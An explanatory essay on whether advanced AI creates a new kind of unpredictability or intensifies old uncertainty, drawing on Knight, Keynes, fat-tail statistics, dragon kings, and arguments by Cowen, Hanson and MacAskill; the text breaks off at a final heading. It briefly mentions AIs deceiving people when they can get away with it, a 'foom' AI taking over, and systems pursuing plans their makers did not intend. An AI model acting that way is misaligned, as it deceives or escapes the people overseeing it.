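# Does Advanced AI Make the Future Unpredictable in a New Way, or Intensify an Old Uncertainty?

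## Risk, radical uncertainty and fat tails

People have long tried to foresee where inventions, wars and epidemics would lead, and have mostly done it badly. Economists, forecasters and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI systems much more capable than today's would make the future unpredictable in a way that no earlier technology did, or would pose the same problem, perhaps in a sharper form.

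People who take the amplification view answer that the long-run future was already impossible to forecast before AI, as the economist Tyler Cowen has argued. AI may speed up change or make the biggest shocks larger or more frequent, and any of these could matter enormously. But they think the uncertainty is still of a familiar kind, so the record of earlier technologies and disasters remains a reasonable guide to how far off forecasts will be.

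People who take the novelty view answer that AI adds a source of unpredictability that earlier technologies lacked, because it may produce minds that exceed our own. A system that reasons better than any person might plan and invent, which a steam engine cannot do, and a forecaster would need to be about as clever as the system to predict what it would come up with. The best-known version of this argument is the "singularity" of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Those who hold this view think the historical record leads us to underestimate the problem, since every surprise in it came from nature or from human beings.

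Much of the disagreement turns on what "unpredictable" means. Economists and statisticians have spent a century separating several conditions that share the word.

### Uncertainty with and without probabilities

Most later writers start from a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. An insurer cannot tell which house will burn, but records of many thousands of houses show roughly how many will. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which nobody can form such a group because the situation is too nearly unique. Knight noted that people facing uncertainty still express their opinions as odds, as so many successes in so many trials, and feel about them as they would about any other probability.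 But they have no record to check those odds against.

Knight did not think the border between risk and uncertainty was sharp. He wrote that even true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when grouped by almost any common feature. This matters for AI because a forecaster who groups it with electricity and railways and a critic who calls it unique disagree about whether it has a useful reference class, meaning a set of past cases from which to estimate the new one. Knight also briefly allowed for occurrences so revolutionary that failing to expect them hardly counts as an error of judgment.

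In *The General Theory of Employment*, John Maynard Keynes (1937) wrote that roulette is not uncertain in the sense that interested him, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that the weather is moderately so. His examples of what he meant by uncertainty were the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, the obsolescence of a new invention, and the place of private wealth-owners in the society of 1970. On these, he wrote, "We simply do not know." People must act anyway, so, Keynes argued, they assume that the present is a better guide to the future than experience warrants, trust that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copy one another. Views that rest on so little can change suddenly and violently. A respectable form of the first habit is still used today in trend extrapolation, which forecasts by continuing the recent curve.

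In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King replace Knight's terms, risk and uncertainty, with resolvable and radical uncertainty. Uncertainty is resolvable if a person can remove it by looking something up or represent it with a known probability distribution. All other uncertainty is radical, including vagueness, ignorance and badly defined problems. On the usual reading of Knight, uncertainty means that we can list the possible outcomes but don't know their probabilities. Kay and King add that the list itself may be incomplete: "We often do not even know the kinds of things that might happen."

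Some theorists deny that any such category exists. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti between the wars, and later Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman, argued that economists may treat people as if they had a numerical probability for every conceivable event. Their best-known argument, the "Dutch book", is that someone whose odds are inconsistent will accept a series of bets that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. Kay, in an article also titled *Radical Uncertainty*, replies that sensible people turn down most bets. That seems only partly satisfactory, since a government that must decide whether to permit something cannot decline to choose. A stronger reply is that the Dutch book argument shows only that probabilities should be consistent. A person's probabilities can be perfectly consistent and still be far from what happens. Experts can therefore state a number for an AI catastrophe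 without it being well founded, and somebody has to check such numbers against outcomes.

Kay's main example is Covid-19. He and King had written before the outbreak that the world must expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist, but Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable an outbreak in Wuhan in December 2019 was. Whether a probability makes sense here depends largely on how specific the event is. Historians can roughly count pandemics per century, so "a pandemic within thirty years" is much closer to Knight's risk than "Wuhan, December 2019" is.

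Policy analysts speak of deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the research organisation RAND, defined it as the condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of these:

- the model that describes the forces shaping the future
- the probabilities to put on the model's variables
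- the value to place on different outcomes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now uses nearly the same wording, according to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024). The clause about values has no counterpart in Knight's distinction, because two people could agree on every forecast about AI and work and still disagree about whether the result would be good. The clause about agreement makes deep uncertainty partly a social condition, since expert disagreement about AI is enough to produce it even if one of the experts is right.

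Uncertainty of this kind does not require AI. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) says experts and decision-makers are "sure to be surprised", and he attributes this to seventy-five years of unprecedented growth in human activity.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It sorts possible catastrophes into events that nobody has imagined, events that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and events already on record. The paper points out that when a new drug appears, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and mainly need to learn how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI the list of harms is itself incomplete, so analysts face Kay and King's problem as well as Knight's. This supports the novelty view only weakly, because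 the list may be incomplete as much because the field is young as because of anything peculiar to AI. Medicine, the paper notes, needed more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that make drug harms countable.

### Fat tails

A separate idea from statistics concerns how large surprises get. On a bell curve, which describes human height fairly well, values become rarer at an accelerating rate as they get further from the average. Statisticians measure that distance in standard deviations, or sigmas. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) gives the chance of exceeding three sigmas as 0.00135, about 1 in 740, and the chance of exceeding six as 9.86 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 1 in a billion. Doubling the distance from three sigmas to six makes the event about 1.4 million times rarer.

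Wealth behaves differently, and so do many financial and natural quantities. They follow something close to a power law, under which, for large sizes,

P(X > x) ≈ C · x^(−α)

where P(X > x) is the probability that an event exceeds size x, C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Doubling the size divides the probability by 2^α, however large the starting size. With an exponent of 1.5 the divisor is about 2.8, so an event twice as large is less than three times rarer. A lower exponent means a fatter tail. (Some researchers quote the exponent of the density curve, which is higher by one, so 2.5 in one paper and 1.5 in another may describe the same data.)

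Taleb illustrates the difference with pairs of people. If two people picked at random have a combined height of 4.1 metres, the most likely split is 2.05 metres each. If they have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split gives nearly all of it to one of them. Under a bell curve, an extreme total comes from several unusual events occurring together. For example, two independent three-sigma events are about 1,800 times as likely as a single six-sigma event. Under a fat tail, an extreme total usually comes from one enormous event. This is a problem for insurers, who depend on losses arriving as many separate events.

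Fat tails also make averages from limited data unreliable, because rare events largely determine the average and take a long time to appear. Taleb calculated how many observations it would take to estimate an average under a fat tail as reliably as 30 observations do under a bell curve.

| Tail exponent | How many times rarer an event twice as large is | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (bell curve) | About 1.4 million (from 3 to 6 sigmas) | 30 |
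| 1.75 | 3.4 | 75 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 567 |
| 1.25 | 2.4 | 574,634 |
| 1.125 | 2.2 | About 6 trillion |

These counts assume extremes in both directions. When the extremes are only on one side, as with deaths or damage, the required count at an exponent of 1.5 rises to 737. An exponent of about 1.13 corresponds to the "80/20" pattern, in which a fifth of the people own four-fifths of the land. In such data, 92 per cent of observations fall below the true average, so the average of a short record will usually be too low. At an exponent of 1 or less, there is no finite average.

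Past maxima also mislead. An engineer who builds a levee to hold the worst flood on record forgets that this flood exceeded the previous record when it came. The next record will probably exceed the last by only a little if the distribution is a bell curve, but it may do so by a great deal if the distribution has a fat tail. In about 55 years of data on the S&P 500, the American share index, Taleb found that a single observation accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the kurtosis, a standard measure of proneness to extremes, whereas the largest observation on a bell curve would contribute about 0.8 per cent. An analyst who calculated the kurtosis just before that observation would have had a very different picture of the market.

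One huge event can show that a tail is fat, but a run of years without one cannot show that it is thin. A few years of AI use without a disaster are therefore weak evidence about the worst that AI could do.

### Extreme outcomes and unlisted outcomes

Fat tails and radical uncertainty are different things. Floods on a well-measured river may have a fat tail, but the type of event is known, and a hydrologist with a good estimate of the tail exponent can put a probability on a flood higher than any yet seen. In Knight's terms, that is risk. Radical uncertainty can also involve minor outcomes, as when a new gadget acquires an inconsequential use that nobody, including its makers, had thought of.

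Taleb distinguishes fat tails from black swans, and Kay and King, who disagree with him on many other points, distinguish them from radical uncertainty. Taleb popularised the term "black swan" for a consequential event outside what an observer can expect or model, and writes of black swans that "it is just that fat tails make them worse." Whether something is a black swan depends on the observer. The attacks of September 11 were one for the victims but not for the attackers. Kay and King write that by radical uncertainty they do not mean "long tails", their term for well-defined events whose low probability someone can estimate.

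Arguments about AI often confuse fat tails with radical uncertainty. A person who says that AI has fat tails may mean that a known hazard, such as a cyberattack, could do far more damage than usual, or that something could happen that nobody has thought of. Known hazards do not belong only to the amplification view, nor unimagined events only to the novelty view. Keynes described radical uncertainty using examples that did not involve thinking machines, and people who take the amplification view say that such uncertainty is old. Showing that AI's consequences are radically uncertain therefore does not settle which view is right.

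In practice the two conditions also overlap, because we can know that an outcome is possible yet have little evidence for its probability. Estimating a tail exponent requires data on extreme events, and short records contain few of them. If the data cannot distinguish an exponent of 1.2 from one of 1.8, the two estimates of the probability of an event at least a hundred times larger than some benchmark differ by a factor of about sixteen.

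### Three things to predict

People who call AI unpredictable may be talking about what a given AI system will do, how fast AI capability will advance, or what society will become as a result. Whether the unpredictability is new or an intensified form of an old uncertainty may depend on which of these they mean. Knight's test of whether anyone can form a group of similar cases helps to show why.

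The behaviour of a given system passes the test best, because developers can run the same system thousands of times and count what it does. But they can do this only in conditions they think to create. Carpenter and colleagues, citing earlier work by Shevlane and colleagues, say that nobody can fully anticipate before release how a model will interact with a complex environment, partly because users find new applications and new ways of prompting it.

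AI capabilities have only one history, so forecasters have no repeated trials to draw on. But much of the progress can be measured on a scale, so a forecaster can predict when models will reach a given score on a test and later find out how large the error was.

Society has only one history, and there is no such scale for measuring what it becomes. Carpenter and colleagues open with a remark by the science fiction writer Frederik Pohl that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not the automobile. Someone in 1900 who could perfectly forecast the speed and price of cars would still have had to work out that there would be traffic jams. Likewise, the social effects of AI could be hard to predict even if progress in its capabilities is predictable.

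Erratic behaviour in individual AI systems need not make society as a whole erratic. Knight observed that a manufacturer can predict what many consumers will want more accurately than a single consumer can predict his own wants, because individual quirks cancel out. The actions of many AI systems might cancel out in the same way, but only if their quirks are largely independent, and thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake on the same day.

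## What would tell the two views apart

The two views can be tested against each other only if each side says beforehand how AI should change the pattern of surprises. Otherwise, both sides could say they had expected the same event. If thousands of copies of one model made the same mistake on the same day, those who take the amplification view would call it an industrial accident on a larger scale, while those who take the novelty view would say that no earlier machine could have failed that way.

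AI could change it in at least five ways:

- Shocks could come faster, so that a decade brings as many as a century used to.
- Each shock could be larger.
- The tail exponent could fall, which makes giant shocks more common relative to moderate ones.
- A separate mechanism could produce extremes that do not fit the curve for the rest. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, calls such events dragon kings.
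- Outcomes could occur that nobody had listed.

Faster and larger shocks fit the amplification view almost by definition. A separate mechanism fits the novelty view, provided that only AI could supply it. Outcomes that nobody listed in advance also fit the novelty view, but only if AI produces them at a higher rate than earlier technologies did. A lower tail exponent is consistent with both views.

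These changes need not go together. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) compiles 174 accidents at nuclear energy facilities since 1946. The rate of costly accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s, and after about 1980 the median damage was roughly 3.5 times smaller. But the tail of the damage distribution became much fatter, with an exponent of about 0.55, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60 per cent of all recorded damage. Part of the shift may come from operators reporting more small accidents. The paper also notes that better safety engineering tends to suppress small failures but often leads to occasional larger ones.

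Insurers think they see something similar in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an index of AI incidents grew by about 100 per cent a year from 2023 to 2025 while an index of usage grew by about 350 per cent a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by some 80 per cent. Meanwhile the worst cases went from a refund policy invented by an airline's chatbot in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025, which Trout and colleagues interpret as a sign of "thickening tails". That seems premature, because the largest of many draws from a fat tail is usually larger than the largest of a few, even if the tail has not changed. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* gives a formula by which the typical size of the largest event grows as n^(1/α), where n is the number of events and α the tail exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, the fourfold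 rise in incidents over those two years would by itself typically make the largest event about 2.5 times larger. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that their incident data are too noisy and cover too short a time for strong conclusions.

### A worked example

Suppose the world suffers an average of one shock a year of size 1 or more, in some unit of damage. Shocks arrive independently, and the tail exponent of their sizes is 1.5. The probability that a given shock exceeds size 100 is 100^(−1.5), or 1 in 1,000. A decade brings about ten shocks, so the expected number above size 100 is 0.01, and the chance of at least one is about 1 per cent.

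Now let AI make shocks come ten times as fast. A decade brings about 100 of them, the expected number above size 100 rises to 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. Alternatively, keep the old pace and lower the exponent to 1. One shock in 100 now exceeds size 100, a decade still brings ten shocks, and the chance is again about 9.5 per cent. An observer who recorded only shocks above size 100 could not tell which change had happened. The two cases differ at other sizes, as the expected numbers of shocks per decade show:

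| What AI changes | Above size 1 | Above size 10 | Above size 100 | Above size 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Shocks come ten times as fast | 100 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Every shock is 4.6 times larger | 10 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| The exponent falls to 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| A separate source adds a 1-in-1,000 chance per decade of a shock above 10,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.011 | 0.001 |

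A faster pace gives about three times as many moderate shocks as a lower exponent does, and a tenth as many enormous ones.

Making every shock 4.6 times larger produces exactly the same tail as making shocks ten times as frequent. If every shock grows by a factor k, the probability of exceeding any large size rises by a factor of k^α. With an exponent of 1.5, a tenfold rise needs k = 10^(1/1.5), or about 4.6. This follows from what Newman calls the scale-free property, which means that a power law keeps its shape whatever unit we measure in. The two cases differ only among small shocks. When shocks are more frequent, about 90 of the 100 in a decade are smaller than 4.6, and when they are larger, none are. Small events are often the worst recorded, so this difference may be invisible. That matters little for the test, because both changes belong to the amplification view.

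The last row is more troubling. A separate source of giant shocks can add as much danger above size 10,000 as a fall in the exponent, but it barely changes the number of moderate shocks, so even a perfect record of moderate shocks would not reveal it.

### How many events a test needs

The usual way to measure a tail exponent is the Hill estimator. The analyst chooses a threshold, divides the size of each event above it by the threshold, takes natural logarithms and averages them. The estimated exponent, α, is one divided by that average. Its standard error is about α/√n, where n is the number of events above the threshold. *The brightness and spatial distributions of terrestrial radio sources* (2013), an astronomy paper, gives this formula in slightly different notation.

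Telling an exponent of 1.5 from an exponent of 1 takes about 36 tail events by the usual loose standard of two standard errors. With an exponent of 1.5 and 36 events, the standard error is 1.5/6, or 0.25, so two standard errors equal the gap of 0.5 between the exponents. This is close to a minimum, because with 36 events the test would detect a real fall to 1 only about half the time. If the analyst also has to estimate the old exponent from a record of the same length, the requirement rises to about 52 events before the change and 52 after. *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes* (2020) explains that usually only the largest observations in real data come close to a power law. An analyst who sets the threshold low to gain more events may therefore measure the wrong thing.

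In the worked example, 36 shocks of size 1 or more take 36 years to accumulate. If the power law holds only above size 10, collecting 36 shocks above that size takes more than 1,100 years at the old exponent. If it holds only above size 100, collecting them takes 36,000 years, or 3,600 if the exponent has already fallen to 1. The process that produces the shocks would change many times before the count was complete. A catastrophe that ended civilisation could occur only once, and nobody would be left to analyse the data. Evidence about the worst events therefore has to come from smaller ones, on the assumption that one curve covers both. That assumption would fail if a separate mechanism produced the worst events.

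The study of war shows how long it can take to tell a real change from luck, even with a long record. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and fitted a power law to the 51 deadliest. From 1940 to 2003 only five large wars began, about one every 13 years, compared with one every six years before that. Many scholars take this "long peace" as a sign that the underlying pattern has changed. But when Clauset simulated a world in which the pattern never changes, 62 per cent of the histories contained a stretch at least as peaceful. The peace would have to last about another hundred years before it could be statistically distinguished from luck. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) cites studies that disagree, finding possible turning points around 1950 or 1965, some of them in broader sets of wars.

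### What a lower exponent would mean

Suppose someone collects enough events and finds that the exponent has fallen. A proponent of the novelty view could cite *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), which treats changes in an exponent over time as signs of real and important shifts in the process behind the events. On this reading, a pure speed-up would not change the exponent, so a fall means that AI has changed the process itself.

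The trouble is that an uneven speed-up can lower the exponent too. Imagine that the damage from a shock grows exponentially at rate g until somebody stops it, and that responders have a constant chance per day, s, of stopping it. The probability that it is still growing after time t is e^(−st), and by then its size is e^(gt). Putting these together gives

P(X > x) = x^(−s/g)

so the tail exponent is simply the rate of stopping divided by the rate of growth. If both double, the exponent stays the same. If damage grows half as fast again while responders stay as slow as before, the exponent falls from 1.5 to 1. *On the Emergence of a Power Law in the Distribution of COVID-19 Cases* (2020) uses closely related mathematics to explain why a few American counties had so many of the early cases. Nothing in such a model requires a new kind of cause, and a person who takes the amplification view can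 fairly claim the result.

Technology may already have moved exponents by this much without any help from AI. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset and colleagues measured the number of people killed or injured in attacks from 1968 to 2006. Converted to tail exponents, their estimates are 1.02 for attacks in the rich countries of the OECD and 1.51 for attacks elsewhere, based on 158 and 438 tail events respectively. They warn that political motives may explain this difference better than industrial technology does. The exponent also varied with the weapon, from about 1.6 for knives to 0.5 for chemical and biological agents, although the estimate for chemical and biological agents is based on 19 attacks and includes one casualty count that they call erroneously high.

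Either side would therefore have to explain a lower exponent before using it as evidence. *Predicted and Verified Deviations from Zipf's law in Ecology of Competing Products* (2011) proposes measuring the growth and disappearance rates directly, calculating the exponent they imply, and comparing it with the observed one. For AI, this comparison would support the amplification view if faster growth and slow responses accounted for the whole fall in the exponent, and would strengthen the novelty view if the exponent fell further than they could explain.

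### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in detail that we should expect such an uneven speed-up. They observe that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI grows hundreds of times faster. Once AI systems can do most of the thinking that research requires, total research effort should grow at roughly the AI rate.

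Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because easy discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, the computing power used to train models stops growing and there is no feedback loop in which AI improves its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade, which is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

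To show what this would be like, they compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would probably have been different and riskier.

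If everything sped up equally, the same history would simply happen faster, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out. The danger is that people would still think and learn at the old pace, and many institutions would keep fixed schedules. The American drug regulator, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held the meeting on the first Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. Equivalently, they write, we can imagine technology advancing at its usual pace while everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In the growth model, damage would spread faster (a higher g) while responders did not improve (the same s). If g rose tenfold, an exponent of 1.5 would drop to 0.15, and a shock 100 times larger would be only half as likely. Limits such as the size of the economy would stop real shocks well short of the largest sizes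 that curve allows.

Some evidence that governments would lag comes from the role-playing exercise Intelligence Rising, in which players act as states and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked back on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024 and reported that government policy was usually slow and reactive and that instability tended to grow. The evidence is weak because it consists of three facilitators' recollections and the rules set up a race from the start.

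The speed-up itself is also open to doubt. More AI labour does not automatically bring more experiments, clinical trials or laboratory equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance without them, and that abundant AI labour would design far better experiments. But in a footnote they consider a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers soon have almost nothing useful to do until slow experiments finish, and concede that the case for a tenfold acceleration is then no longer clear.

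Most of this argument supports the amplification view. Suppose forecasters in some field can beat a simple baseline up to about ten years ahead. If change becomes ten times faster and their skill stays the same, they will beat it only up to about one year ahead. A shorter prediction horizon is therefore not by itself evidence of novelty, and researchers would have to compare it with the amount of change that took place. But parts of the paper support the other view. It says that most future technologies might be ones nobody has yet imagined, and it counts an AI takeover among the possible challenges.

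### Dragon kings

The word "king" refers to the wealth of monarchs, which lies far above the curve that describes their subjects' wealth, and "dragon" suggests a different kind of animal. Sornette's simplest example is Paris, which is several times larger than expected from the sizes of other French cities. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government. Another example is a block of material under stress. Small cracks release energy in amounts that follow a power law, but the final rupture releases many times more than the largest of these cracks.

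The mechanism is easier to see in stock markets. The Nasdaq index falls 10 per cent in a day about once in four years, or one trading day in a thousand. If daily falls were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, or about once in four million years. Yet markets have had many crashes of that size in recent decades, because frightened investors copy one another and one day's losses bring on the next. About 99 per cent of the market's runs of losses fit a single distribution, but Sornette reports that statistical tests reject the idea that the few largest belong to it.

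He argues that dragon kings appear when a system's parts are similar and strongly coupled. In one experiment he describes, nine rats given a low dose of a drug that causes convulsions had seizures whose energies followed a power law. Nineteen rats given the highest dose they could tolerate, which coupled their neurons more strongly, also had a cluster of very large seizures.

AI could push parts of the economy in the same direction. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 per cent of deployments, and that AI agents, unlike human employees, can all receive an update at once. But a crash caused by identical AI agents would resemble one caused by investors who copy one another, and so would fit the amplification view fairly well. A dragon king would support the novelty view only if it came from something that coupling among ordinary parts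 cannot produce, such as a system pursuing a plan that its makers did not intend.

Formal models with a separate AI tail already exist. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) considers an AI-driven warehouse robot. It starts from the failure record of ordinary machines and adds a small probability, ε, that a failure comes from a fat-tailed distribution instead. This is much like the last row of the worked example and has the same weakness, which is that experts have to choose ε by judgement until enough failures accumulate. It may also be hard to distinguish a separate mechanism from a fat tail. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), Perrier finds mathematically that, in some circumstances, the chance that an AI system jumps suddenly past a threshold closely matches the tail of the resulting damage.

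Sornette thinks a separate mechanism can make the future easier to predict, because a distinct process may show distinct symptoms. He says engineers in the European aerospace industry routinely predict when pressure tanks will burst by listening to them crackle under rising stress. In *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025), he says his group gave advance warning of the 2006 peak in American house prices and of large falls in Chinese shares. Those are his own accounts of his successes, and in *Dragon-kings* (2012), Sornette and Ouillon call the field "very delicate and difficult", partly because data are so scarce. Seismologists, for instance, dispute whether single faults produce dragon-king earthquakes or whether the apparent excess of large earthquakes comes from how researchers divide up the map. Still, extremes from an unfamiliar source would support the novelty view much more strongly if they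 came without warning signs.

### Observable tests

None of the shock models can represent an outcome that nobody has listed, because they require us to choose what to measure in advance. One remedy is to publish a list of expected harms, wait, and then calculate the share of actual harms that were not on it. We would need the same figure for other young technologies to tell whether a high share is unusual.

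The largest events are too rare to be useful, so most of the evidence has to come from ordinary observation. Some is already accumulating in forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to questions about AI and other subjects. Any comparison of their accuracy on AI with their accuracy elsewhere has to account for how quickly each field is changing and how long its record is, because forecasters do worse in fast-changing fields and have little to learn from when the record is short.

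The novelty view concerns minds that exceed our own, but it can be tested earlier if its supporters also claim that prediction should become harder as AI approaches and passes human ability at a task, beyond what the faster pace explains. Researchers can look for that now, at least in tasks where AI already does better than people. Without such a claim, supporters might say that no evidence from weaker systems counts against the view, and it could not be refuted until it was too late to matter.

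| What to observe | If the amplification view is right | If the novelty view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors on AI compared with other fields | Similar to errors in other fast-changing fields, after allowing for the amount of change | Larger even after that allowance, and growing as AI passes the forecasters' own ability |
| Prediction horizon | Shrinks roughly in proportion to the speed-up | Shrinks by more than the speed-up explains |
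| Old trend lines | Mostly survive, perhaps with a steeper slope, so that trend extrapolation remains hard to beat | Break as AI takes over research, without settling on a new slope that forecasters can use |
| Surprises inside AI systems | Resemble faults in other complex technology and become rarer with testing | Become more common with capability and include strategies that no tester thought of |
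| Volatility in the wider world | More or larger shocks of familiar kinds, with causes that analysts can trace to speed, scale or shared suppliers | Shocks outside the existing categories, which analysts trace to plans or inventions of AI systems |

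## The argument that the future was already unforeseeable

Cowen begins by arguing that recent life has been unusual. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), an essay on the blog Marginal Revolution, he wrote that most living Americans have lived only in a time when America dominated much of the world, which kept them physically safe, and when technology did not change radically. Except for people who remember the Second World War or fought in Korea or Vietnam, nearly everyone has been living in a bubble "outside of history". Cowen expects AI to end the technological calm, and he thinks events in Ukraine and Taiwan may end the political calm. He believes people will then be back in "moving" history, and that hardly anyone is ready for it.

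Cowen mainly compares AI with the printing press. The press made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, and he suggests that it contributed to the Wars of Religion. He writes that nobody at the beginning had any real idea of this, and that nobody at the start of the fossil fuel era knew what coal and oil would bring. He thinks people can imperfectly forecast the effects of such a technology over the short term, but not over the medium or long term. He applies this to the heads of AI companies and to their fiercest critics.

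Cowen concludes that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is unlikely, including those in which AI destroys humanity. He also explains why people who reason about AI at length tend to become gloomy. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story of destruction is short and easy to tell, while nobody can describe in advance how a working future society would hang together. On this account, growing pessimism tells us which stories are easy to tell and little about which are likely. (He goes on to argue that we should press ahead with AI, a step that Scott Alexander attacked in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* on the blog Astral Codex Ten.)

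The claim about scenarios is weaker than it sounds, because "AI ends civilisation" covers a great many scenarios. Each is unlikely mostly because it is detailed, as with Kay's Wuhan outbreak. If a hundred independent paths led to the same result, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the chance of that result would be nearly 10 per cent.

Cowen's agnosticism also has limits that he does not discuss, since he is confident about the size of the coming change and agnostic only about its content. In *Thinking about Life with AI*, a post on Daily Nous, the philosopher Justin Weinberg pointed out that it is itself a bold prediction to say that AI will overturn most people's lives and that its effects will be as unpredictable as those of fire or printing.

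Whether recent decades were calm is also debatable. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to *The Black Swan*, Taleb writes that the effect of unforeseen, high-impact events has been growing for some ten thousand years and began to accelerate during the industrial revolution. Several of his examples fall within Cowen's bubble, including the 1987 stock market crash, the collapse of the Soviet bloc and the spread of the internet. He attributes the increase to feedback loops, in which events cause further events (people buy a book because other people bought it), and to the speed at which information now travels.

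This disagreement affects how we should read forecasters' track records. If Cowen is right, today's forecasters built their records in decades that were easy to predict, and they will do worse once major changes resume. If Taleb is right, those decades were already part of a long rise in unpredictability. That would give the amplification view a precedent, because technology would have made the world less predictable without adding a new kind of mind. Both writers rely on lists of surprises compiled afterwards instead of measuring predictability, and such lists leave out the events people correctly expected.

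### Hanson's unaligned descendants

The economist Robin Hanson, who had criticised Vinge's singularity as early as 1998, defends a similar position on different grounds. In a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he argued that fear of AI is mostly the discomfort people feel about any distant future once somebody shows it to them in plausible detail. Usually they can dismiss such visions as science fiction, but chatbots have made this one hard to dismiss. His argument that the future was going to be alarming anyway has three premises:

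- Humans are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown.
- Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at rates that roughly followed the rates of technological and economic change.
- Past trends and the best theories suggest that technological and economic change will become more than 50 times faster within the next century or so.

If all three are true, our descendants will soon have values, beliefs and habits very different from ours, even without AI. Hanson calls these descendants "unaligned", the term AI researchers use for a system whose goals differ from its makers' goals. At fifty times the present rate, twenty years would bring as much change as a thousand years do now. People alive today might therefore live alongside, and come into conflict with, descendants who are alien to them and more powerful.

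Hanson then compares this future with the one that most worried his followers on Twitter, in which a single AI suddenly improves itself (or "fooms"), conquers everything and kills everyone. He sees three main differences. The AI would come from metal and mathematics instead of biology and parenting, the change would happen much faster (which he finds implausible), and one dominant AI would be less likely than a world of competitors to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the AI's origin matters much. His followers said they feared unaligned AIs far more than unaligned humans because humans would still share more of our values, but he found they could say little about why.

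The weakest step in the argument seems to be the link between economic and cultural change. Until now both have depended on human beings, who take nearly two decades to grow up and learn most of their values from other people. If the economy sped up fifty-fold because machines were doing the work, human culture might not keep pace, and the machines' values might change fastest. AI would then change the future in a way that human descendants alone could not.

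Hanson gave a fuller picture in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, an essay for the magazine Quillette in April 2023. He expects change to be fast but not "lumpy". He writes that most innovation, even during the industrial revolution, has come in small steps, and that single inventions have rarely changed everything at once. He thinks the most likely outcome is something like lawful capitalism, in which many organisations supply competing AIs and test them closely because the organisations are liable for the damage their AIs do. He grants that AIs may act strangely in unfamiliar situations and deceive people when they can get away with it, but says the same of humans.

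Hanson also thinks that economists can analyse a world of very capable AIs with the tools they have. Much of their theory already describes idealised agents who always make the best possible move, and corporations and governments already perform mental tasks far beyond any individual. Some people fear that as AIs become more intelligent than their owners, they will collect larger "agency rents", the gains that an agent can keep for itself because its employer cannot see exactly what it is doing. Hanson replies that the economics literature so far offers no support for this. His reply is only slightly reassuring, because the agents economists have studied were nearly all human and close to their employers in intelligence, while Hanson himself begins the essay by calling AI "a new kind of being".

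Cowen and Hanson both think people exaggerate what is special about AI, but their arguments do not fit together well. Hanson predicts a fifty-fold acceleration and names a most likely scenario. If nobody can foresee the medium term, as Cowen says, Hanson cannot know either of these things.

### Predicting the wheel

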